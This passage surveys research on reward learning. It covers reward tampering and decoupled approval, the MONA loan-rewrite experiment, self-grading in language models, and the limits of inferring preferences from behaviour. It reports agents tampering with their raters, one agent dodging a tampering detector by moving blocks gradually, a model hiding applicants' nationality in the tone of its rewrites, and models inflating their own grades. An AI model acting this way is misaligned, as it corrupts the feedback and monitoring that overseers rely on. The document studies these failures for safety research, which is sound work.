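A robot with only two sources may have no majority to settle a conflict between them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, studied reward functions learned from two sources, at least one of which rests on a wrong model of the evidence. Multiplying the probabilities, the usual way to combine evidence, is then unsafe. They propose that the robot fall back on a wider range of possible reward functions. This makes it more cautious but less informed, and every method they tried had to trade caution against information.

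### Asking about one action while taking another

Ratings can be decoupled from the behaviour that might corrupt them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from agents that learn from *approval*. The rater scores an action by how good she expects its long-term consequences to be, so the agent only needs to choose the highest-scoring action and does not plan ahead for future ratings. But if an action interferes with the rating system, the agent receives the rating for that action after the interference.

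One remedy is to describe each action to the rater and wait for her score before acting. *Decoupled approval* avoids the wait. At every step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the rater about the other, and learns only from her answer.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, which can be thought of as tidying, with a true approval of 1, and tampering, with a true approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken sees 1 for tidying and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that a decoupled agent takes each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, the rating is 10 too high half the time, so the average is 6 for tidying and 5 for tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so tidying still rates 1 higher.

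The proof generalises this cancellation. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ its true approval and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. A *policy gradient* method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the rating times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Because $c$ depends on the action taken and not on $k$, the average change is

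$$\mathbb E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to one. This leaves the change that honest ratings would have produced.

Even when the actions are drawn independently at each step, high ratings can still become associated with tampering. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of each action's value while the policy changes. When the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, which creates the association. Uesato and colleagues correct this by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent seldom asks about. With the correction, the agent favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling.

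They also tested the method in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks stores its latest rating. The agent can push the blocks. These are the results for the main task, with policy gradients used for both approval agents:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
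| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learning from a true reward it cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval without planning ahead, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The 0.3 difference in true reward between the two approval agents is too small to mean much, since results varied by up to one point between training runs. The agent with the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and often escaped detection.

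Other tests gave mixed results on how much decoupling matters. On a second 3D task, both approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes, perhaps because their simulated rater had learned to disapprove of tampering. In 1,000 randomly generated small worlds where corruption outweighed reward, the decoupled agent reached at least 80% of the rater's performance every time, while the agent without decoupling did so in 35% of worlds.

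The ratings in the 3D experiments came from a network that had trained on the true reward, and most agents practised for about 100 million steps. A person could not supply that many ratings, and might find it hard to judge actions the agent never takes. The guarantee also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise only their own ratings, such as an assistant persuading its owner that persuasion is good for her. *REALab* (2020), which describes the simulated world, acknowledges that it offers fewer ways to tamper than real life does, and that its rating devices are more separate from the task than human raters are.

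### Later tests of related methods

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also combines approval with agents that do not plan ahead for reward, and one of its experiments shows how an apparently independent rating can bring the problem back. A language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on them from the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its wording. The model stopped doing this when its rewrites were rated on how good they seemed and it could not benefit from later rewards.

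Farquhar and colleagues then tried a rating method they describe as "conceptually related to decoupled approval". A frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from each rewritten text, and the result served as the rating for the rewrite. The model being trained learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen model picked up the signal. This is not a direct test of decoupled approval, which rates an action the agent has not necessarily taken, because each rewrite could still influence its own rating through the loan decision. But it does show that adding a second system is not enough if the agent's action can affect what that system reports.

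The assumption that approval is accurate also needs testing. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests it in a grid world from the same project, where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the published reference data, an ordinary learner cheated in 91.5% of cases, while an agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with networks that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, so it may have avoided cheating mainly because it had not learned to do much.

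Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler kind of separation on two small language models that graded their own work. When a model's grade was also its reward, its grades for summaries exceeded their measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward came only from an outside measure, the excess was still about 0.55. On arithmetic and on judging the tone of film reviews, where the right answers are clear, the excess was close to zero or negative. Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate grades but did not make the models good judges of their own summaries. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it realised that people use them to decide whether to deploy it.

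## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Watching a person can expose a false reward only if the robot can work out what she wants from what she does. Under the noisy-rationality model, her choices alone cannot fully determine this, because the probability of a choice depends on her reliability $\beta$ and the reward $r$ only through their product. Suppose she goes round the rug 73% of the time. She may prefer the detour by one unit and have $\beta = 1$, or prefer it by half a unit and have $\beta = 2$. She may also prefer crossing the rug by one unit and have $\beta = -1$, meaning she tends to pick the worse option. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer cannot distinguish them. The robot rules out the last one only because its designers assumed that $\beta$ is positive.

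### Rescaled rewards and untried surroundings

Even perfectly optimal behaviour does not fully determine the reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards have no fixed unit or zero point. Someone who gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from four rooms will act exactly like someone who gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, whatever the layout of the house. Observation alone cannot show which numbers are right, but a robot that serves one person doesn't need to know.

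A more serious difficulty is that a person's surroundings may never make her choose between the things she might want. In Amin and Singh's example, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. She may care only about x, or she may also like square y, which is on the way. Changing the maze's walls can show which explanation is right. If she settles for y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, she must value y, and the robot also learns roughly how much.

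Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter can freely rearrange the environment, the number of experiments needed to learn a person's goals grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. The experimenter first offers her a choice between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs at once. Each round halves the number of candidates for her favourite state, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 states. A similar search finds the state she likes least. The experimenter then offers her every other state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until she is indifferent.

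In one simulation, an experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method tested had a maximum error of more than 5. A passive robot can't build walls. It has to wait for events such as a burst pipe closing the hall or the owner moving house, and she may never face the choice that would show which goals she has.

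This ambiguity can do harm because a reward function that fits perfectly in one house can fail in the next. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, gives a trivial example. One can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Suppose the owner turns left at the foot of the stairs on 90% of mornings because the kitchen is there. Turning left then gets a reward of −0.1 and turning right −2.3, which reproduces her behaviour exactly. If she moves to a house with the kitchen on the right, a robot with this reward function will still predict that she turns left.

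This is a special case of a general pattern. Let $\gamma$ be the weight a person gives to the next step relative to the present one, and let $h$ assign any number at all to each state. The reward function

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E[h(s') \mid s,a] - h(s)$$

produces the same behaviour as $r$. The person collects $h$ on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so over a whole journey the additions cancel, apart from a fixed amount at the start. But the expected value of $h(s')$ depends on where each action leads in the present house. When the layout changes and $r'$ stays the same, the additions no longer cancel. A better algorithm would not help, since, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, the data would look the same under either reward function.

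Observing a person in more than one environment helps. Rawat and Rust report a proof that behaviour in two environments is enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns her goals into actions.

### Three explanations of a biscuit

A person's *planner* is the process that turns her goal into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about the goal without knowing the planner. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching her.

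A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, so the policy alone cannot rule out any goal. Their proof pairs each reward function with the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

They then construct three pairs for any given policy. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Suppose she takes a biscuit.

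| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What a robot serving this goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the biscuit and is rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$ | Bring her biscuits |
| She wants nothing and acts by rote | Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| She hates the biscuit and is anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$ | Keep biscuits away from her |

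She takes the biscuit in every row. Watching her in other kitchens would not help, because $\pi$ already describes what she does there and all three pairs reproduce $\pi$. The first row looks sensible only because the example is a biscuit. Applied to her whole life, it implies that she wanted to burn the toast and lose her keys. Mindermann and Armstrong add that, since any goal is possible, Everitt and colleagues' proven lower bound on worst-case regret for corrupted rewards applies here too.

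### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists meet theories that fit the same data equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could tell them apart and an engineer could use either. When the theories are about a person's preferences, the choice between them has consequences as soon as a machine acts on it. A reader's comment on the essay gives examples. An AI could conclude that a coffee drinker would rather not need coffee, or that people want heroin, since they would enjoy it if they tried it, and abstain by mistake. With a suitable account of human error, either conclusion fits what people do.

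Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the whole policy, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only that policy program and a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum.

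A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference. The person's policy shows what she pays, but not how much of that price comes from her taste and how much comes from the irrelevant number.

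The argument that realistic pairs of planner and reward are longer is informal, and Mindermann and Armstrong call it a conjecture. It rests partly on many failed attempts to find a simple rule that separates goals from mistakes. It also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language that describes the realistic pair in a single symbol. Even without the conjecture, simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite in any ordinary language. If every reward in the realistic pair has its sign reversed, and the planner reverses the signs again before it starts, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

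The robot needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about the goal or the planner that observation can't supply. One example is that people seldom work against their own aims. Another is that a choice made after careful thought is better evidence of a person's goal than one made when tired. Noisy rationality with a positive $\beta$ is a much stronger assumption of this kind. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few weak assumptions, combined with data, will be enough. They note that people constantly judge one another's wishes and lapses, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well, they conclude that people must share some normative assumptions.

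A designer makes a normative assumption even in dismissing an easy case, such as someone who hates biscuits and is anti-rational. That assumption doesn't settle more ordinary cases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A robot could predict her smoking very well by assuming that she values it.

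### Good predictions from a slightly wrong model

A robot will normally have a model of how people choose, and the model will be slightly wrong. Training the model to predict behaviour better won't necessarily improve the robot's estimate of the person's goal. Suppose the robot's owner practises scales on the piano for 99 evenings and gives a concert on the hundredth. Under one model, she simply enjoys scales, and the probability that she practises is 99% every evening. Under another, she is working towards the concert. The second model is right about her goal but slightly wrong about how she organises her time, so it gives only a 94% probability to what she actually does each evening.

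The first model gives the whole sequence a probability of $0.99^{99} \times 0.01$, or about 0.0037. The second gives it $0.94^{100}$, or about 0.0021. If both models started out equally likely, the robot now favours the wrong one by 1.8 to 1, and more observation makes it more confident in the wrong goal, with the odds reaching 19 to 1 after five such concerts. If the owner could prepare just as well in half the time, the robot might keep her from doing so.

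Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a person who can look only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. In their simulations, using the wrong model of a person did far more damage than differences between kinds of irrationality.

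*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in tasks with continuous actions such as steering, a robot can badly misjudge a person's goal even when its model of their behaviour is very accurate. For any set of observed actions, and however closely the model has to match the person, there is a possible person who matches it that closely but whose goal the robot infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The construction is artificial, though, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, as if a driver had a special liking for a steering angle of 12.31 degrees and none for 12.32.

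Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the true reward function and $\tilde\theta$ the robot's estimate. Let $\pi^*$ be the person's actual policy and $\tilde\pi$ the robot's model of it. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right].$$

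$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. Halving this divergence halves the upper limit on the error in the inferred goal. The constant $c$ comes from a condition on how behaviour responds to reward. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become more attractive again as that reward rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her choose vanilla instead. Many natural biases met this condition in experiments, but a simple navigation problem violates it.

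The right-hand side of the formula measures how well the model predicts behaviour *given the true goal*, which a robot that doesn't know the goal can't check. The robot can check only how well its model predicts behaviour under the goal it has inferred, and in the piano example the wrong answer does better on that check. Hong and colleagues also assume that the right model would lead to a single reward function, so they set aside the ambiguity from untried surroundings.

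*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of people will be completely free of such errors, so it matters which errors are tolerable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how far a person may depart from each standard model before inference fails. According to the summary of this result in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a robot that assumes noisy rationality learns the right behaviour only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. A careless person can meet this condition, but the smoker, who picks the worse option nearly every day, does not.

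### What the replies assume

Evans and colleagues infer a person's biases together with her goal. One bias they allow is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its value. Someone who discounts this way takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts as only \$55. Yet she prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, and switches to the \$100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

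A woman sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another woman foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of preferences, false beliefs, discounting and random error best explain each route. For example, it can allow for someone walking towards a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

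In one test, the same person ended up at the doughnut shop twice and once took the longer route to the café. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as random error. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. That is close to an even split, so it shows little agreement, but it suggests that people don't simply count visits. Clearer evidence came from a test with 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café on other days. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route.

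Evans and colleagues add the assumption that people go wrong in a fixed list of ways. Their setting for random error runs from zero, which is pure chance, up to perfect choice, so it rules out anti-rational people from the start. A bias that isn't on the list will still distort the inferred goal. Because they test the program against human opinion, they can show at most that its normative assumptions match people's.

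Schwarzer and colleagues train a network on examples of behaviour labelled with the true reward, so that it learns directly, without a list, what goal a given kind of behaviour indicates. They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, this method approaches the best performance that the behaviour allows. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards that destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Standard methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

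In another experiment, the arm reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case for the mirror image of the goal. That case is close to the anti-rational planner in the biscuit example. The method worked well as long as the error was consistent, because the labels show whether the planner is acting for or against its goal, which behaviour alone can't show.

The method assumes that someone knows the true reward in the training cases and that people will later behave as they did in those cases. In a simulator, the programmer wrote the reward and can label as many states as needed. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. The robot sometimes learned a reward function it could exploit when the labels missed places it later explored. An experimenter can assign people a goal, for instance by paying them to collect red tiles, but they may pursue it differently from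 a goal of their own. Schwarzer and colleagues describe learning from estimated rewards, such as those inferred from preferences or facial expressions, as an open problem.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is about a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as someone trying different kinds of film. The first of its two assumptions about how she learns is only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her latest choice, but can't learn how she ranks the alternatives. If she watches only thrillers, she may love them and dislike everything else, or she may like all kinds of film equally.

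The second assumption is that she becomes noisily rational as her estimates of her own tastes improve. Her mistakes then reveal the rest of her preferences. If $p(a)$ is the share of the time she has chosen option $a$, the observer can estimate its reward as

$$\hat R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p(a) - \text{average of } \log p \text{ over all options}\right).$$

Suppose she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The paper proves that the average error shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough and keeps trying every option often enough. It fixes the sum of the rewards because only the differences between them affect her choices. But the formula divides by $\beta$, which the observer must already know. With $\beta = -1$, the same choices would make westerns her favourite. The paper therefore doesn't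 require her to know her own tastes already, but it keeps the normative assumption that her choices tend towards what she likes.

### Whether ratings escape the problem

Pressing a thumbs-up button is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to ratings too. An owner who presses it after the robot tidies may want a tidy room, may press it out of habit, or may dislike tidiness and reward the opposite of what she wants. As with the rug, reversing every reward and the sign of $\beta$ in the Bradley-Terry formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The ambiguity remains even if her ratings agree with the rest of her behaviour. If she takes biscuits and also praises the robot for bringing them, reversing her goal and both of her planners together leaves every prediction the same.

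Ratings make it easier to find a plausible assumption about how a person's behaviour relates to her goals, because comparing two clips doesn't require her to plan ahead or resist temptation. A smoker may light a cigarette and still give a thumbs-down to a robot that buys her a packet. Her smoking and her rating point to different goals, and neither shows which one to trust. Many people would trust the rating, but that choice is also a normative assumption.

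Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. In another study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. A robot might therefore infer a different goal if it asked for ratings at a different time or in a different order. Modelling the rater's beliefs can correct some of her mistakes, but that model needs its own assumptions.

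If designers assume that ratings mostly reflect the goal, the ratings could serve as the labels that Schwarzer and colleagues' method needs. The robot could compare the owner's ratings with her behaviour in the same situations and learn, for example, that she goes to the biscuit tin when she is tired, even though she gives biscuits a low rating. It could then interpret her behaviour in the much larger part of her life that she never rates. But any consistent mistake in the ratings would carry over into these interpretations. If she overrates rooms that merely look tidy, the robot may infer that she wants things under the sofa when she pushes them there.

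## Experiments with simulated humans

In a simulation, researchers set the person's goal and hide it from the robot, so they can measure exactly how much reward the robot loses when its estimate is wrong. With a real owner, they can't check the estimate against the goal itself. In a simulation they can also change one thing at a time, such as whether the simulated person is trying to teach.

### Working backwards from a room

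The intact vase in Alice's room can be strong evidence that she cares about it. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times, and each time the path through the vase was as short as the path around it. If she doesn't mind breaking the vase, she avoids it on half of her crossings, and it survives all ten about 0.1% of the time. If she prefers it whole by one unit and $\beta = 1$, she avoids it on 73% of crossings, and it survives all ten 4.4% of the time. A robot that started at 50% should be 98% sure that she cares. After three crossings, it would have been 76% sure. If the vase stands in a corner she never passes, it survives either way and the robot learns nothing.

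The algorithm of Shah and colleagues does this without a record of her crossings. It describes each state by a few features, such as the number of broken vases, and gives each feature a weight. The weights $\theta$ make up the reward function. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended in $s_0$, the room as the robot finds it, assuming that Alice is noisily rational. It looks for the weights that make this total, $P(s_0 \mid \theta)$, as large as possible, with a mild preference for small weights. It starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, in the direction

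$$\nabla_\theta \ln P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} P(\text{past} \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln P(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

Ordinary IRL would compute the last factor if the robot had watched that past happen. The robot didn't watch any of the possible pasts, so it averages over all of them, giving more weight to those that are more likely given the room.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions leave something out. The robot adds the inferred reward to the instructed one. They compared this robot with two cautious robots that have no model of Alice. One loses reward for any change to the room's features. The other loses reward when its actions prevent it from reaching states it could have reached if it had done nothing.

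| Test | Instructions alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples in a basket, no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions omit it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
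| Vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change breaks the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The inferring robot puts no weight on the train's position, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted. In the apple test, the inferring robot works out that it should pick more apples because the basket, which used to be empty, now holds two. Neither of the cautious robots can do that, because their penalties only discourage change.

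In the battery test, one of two batteries is gone and the train is running. The robot correctly infers that Alice wants the train to run, but it also wrongly infers that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would have left the room in nearly the same state. The mistake is harmless here because both preferences lead the robot to put the remaining battery in the train. But this is the same ambiguity that arises in untried surroundings, and it could matter in a house with other uses for batteries.

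The far-away vase is the corner case from the calculation above. Alice's route never went near it, so the robot gives it almost no weight and walks through it. The robot does better if it doesn't know where Alice started, because it then considers pasts in which her shortest route would have gone through the vase. It counts the vase's survival as evidence that she cares about it, and goes around. This method is hardly dependable, since it reaches the right answer by giving weight to events that didn't happen.

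The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting in the room. If it assumes too short a time, it stays unsure what she wants. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much she values the things she works for, because someone who picks only two apples in 100 steps seems not to care much about them. In these tests, a wrong assumption at worst left the robot doing about as well as it would have with its instructions alone.

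Some preferences leave no trace of this kind. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the air but did not put there. The method also treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plan, so a robot that arrived while she was still redecorating might infer that she likes having dust sheets on the sofa.

### Larger worlds and longer pasts

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) sampled pasts instead. They trained one network to predict the action that led to the present state and another to predict the state before that action. Alternating between the two produces a plausible past. The algorithm then simulates forward from the start of that past, acting as someone with the currently estimated reward would, and compares this forward run with the sampled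 past. If the estimate is that Alice likes breaking vases, the vase breaks in the forward run but stays whole in the sampled past, which has to end in the observed room. The algorithm then raises the estimated reward for intact vases.

The experiments used bodies in a physics simulator, including a two-legged "cheetah". A program trained on the true reward took the role of the human, and the robot saw only snapshots of it, which included the speed of each joint. The table gives the true reward for running, averaged over three training runs. The crude method in the last column ignores the past and rewards the robot for staying in states that resemble the snapshots.

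| Task | Trained on the true reward | Snapshots | Simulating the past | Resembling the snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 1 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| | | 10 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 1 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| | | 10 | 7,917 | 12,829 |

A single snapshot was enough to teach some running, which is impressive, but reconstructing the past contributed little, because a cheetah in mid-stride already looks like it is running. The crude method did about as well at running forwards, where results varied a lot between runs, and far better at running backwards.

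Reconstruction helped when the snapshot's appearance was a poor guide to the human's goals. In the battery world, the crude method inferred a reward for leaving batteries unused, because the observed room still had one. When the cheetah balanced on its front leg, only the full method came close to copying the skill from the snapshot's features. Lindner and colleagues judged this from videos because there was no true reward for measuring the skill. The cheetah still sometimes fell on its back. Optimising the inferred reward harder made the balancing worse, with more falls and some forward flips.

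Pasts of up to 30 steps gave worse results than pasts of 10 because errors in the backward networks accumulated. A household has a much longer history, usually shaped by several people. Bob's room may also be a mess because he is too busy to tidy it, in which case an agent can learn little from the mess about how clean he would like the room to be.

When the rules of the world are known, finding likely pasts can take little computation. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) borrows a technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera instead of forwards from every lamp. In a seven-by-seven grid, ten sampled paths per goal gave inferences of similar quality to an earlier method that needed over 300,000. When shown a figure standing next to a green key, the program infers that the figure wants the blue gem behind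 the locked door. Its predictions matched people's judgements in three behavioural studies. This is evidence about how people interpret a scene, and their interpretations can be wrong.

### An agent with a reason to notice anger

Alice's robot started with a model of her. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, asked whether an agent pursuing its own reward would learn to represent a person's preferences without being told to.

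The agent shares a grid world with a simulated human and gets reward for pressing a button that collects apples. If it takes too many, the human gets angry and starts taking them back, which reduces the agent's reward. A second button switches on an electric fence that scares the human off. The fence lowers the agent's reward at every step while it is on, so the best strategy is to switch it on only when the human is about to get angry. The agent sees all this as an image, with randomised colours and positions.

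After training, Wichers recorded the agent's *activations*, the numbers its network computes in turning an image into a decision. He then trained a separate classifier on 50 labelled examples to predict from these activations whether the human was satisfied, meaning neither angry nor scared away. He tested it on 500 other examples. This test measures how much observation helps in the third way, by supplying concepts that let a few ratings generalise.

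The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen state in which the human is satisfied above a randomly chosen state in which he isn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

| What the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.93 |
| The single most informative activation | 0.88 |
| The raw image | 0.80 |
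| The agent's estimates of how good each action is | 0.79 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| The raw image in that agent's world | 0.78 |
| A compressed version of the image from an autoencoder | 0.60 |

The classifier puts one pair in five in the wrong order when it uses the raw image, and about one in fourteen when it uses the agent's activations. The agent computes its activations from the image, so they can't contain anything about the human's current mood that the image lacks. But training had already taught the agent which parts of the image to combine, so the classifier didn't have to learn this from 50 examples.

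An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. Wichers's autoencoder rebuilt images well enough for a person to count the apples, but the compressed images were the worst input tested. Keeping the information wasn't enough because the autoencoder wasn't trained to make the human's mood easy to pick out.

The most informative comparison is with the agent that lost nothing when the human took its apples. This agent saw the same human get angry and take apples, and its network also learned to process images to earn reward, but its activations were barely more useful than the raw image (0.79 against 0.78). The gain appeared only when the human's mood affected the agent's own reward.

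This result gives some support to the expectation that agents will learn about people as a by-product of working among them, but it also suggests a limit. The agent had a reason to track whether the human was about to take its apples, and it used what it learned to time an electric fence. In this world, whether the human is about to take apples happens to coincide with whether he is satisfied. The agent would have had no more reason than the comparison agent to notice someone who was unhappy but harmless.

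The result comes from one grid world with one rule for anger. A later attempt to extend it found a much smaller advantage in a similar grid world (0.91 against 0.89 for a network trained on images) and none in a scenario based on the video game *Doom*, where both scored 0.82. Wichers proposed, as future work, using the classifier as a reward and repeating the process as the agent learned more. A classifier that ranks ordinary states well may still fail on the unusual states that an agent would seek out to raise its score.

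### What a robot loses when nobody teaches it

Neither Alice nor the angry neighbour tries to inform the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a navigation task to measure how much worse a robot does when the human doesn't try to inform it. A simulated human steers the robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward rises and falls across the grid according to either 3 or 10 features, whose weights only the human knows.

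One version of the human behaves as an ordinary expert. She heads straight for the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where the best spot is but very little else. The other version chooses her path $\tau$ to maximise

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along her path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the average total the robot would expect from someone with her goal. The first term is the reward she collects. The second penalises her for straying from $\phi_\theta$, because the robot learns by matching features, and $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to be understood. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she visits both high-reward areas instead of settling in one, and the robot infers the rewards much more accurately.

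Both versions were tested on the same 500 randomly drawn reward functions. With the teaching human, the robot had significantly less regret, and its estimates were closer to the true reward by two other measures. By those two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because a short path can't demonstrate ten features. The robot was identical in both conditions and always assumed it was watching an ordinary expert, so the whole difference came from what the human chose to show.

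Regret also depended on how reliable the robot assumed the human to be, and it was lowest when the robot assumed moderate reliability. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different rewards would lead to the same best path, so the human has no way to show the robot which reward is hers.

In the best joint strategy for the paperclip game, the human makes one paperclip and one staple whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55. An ordinary expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

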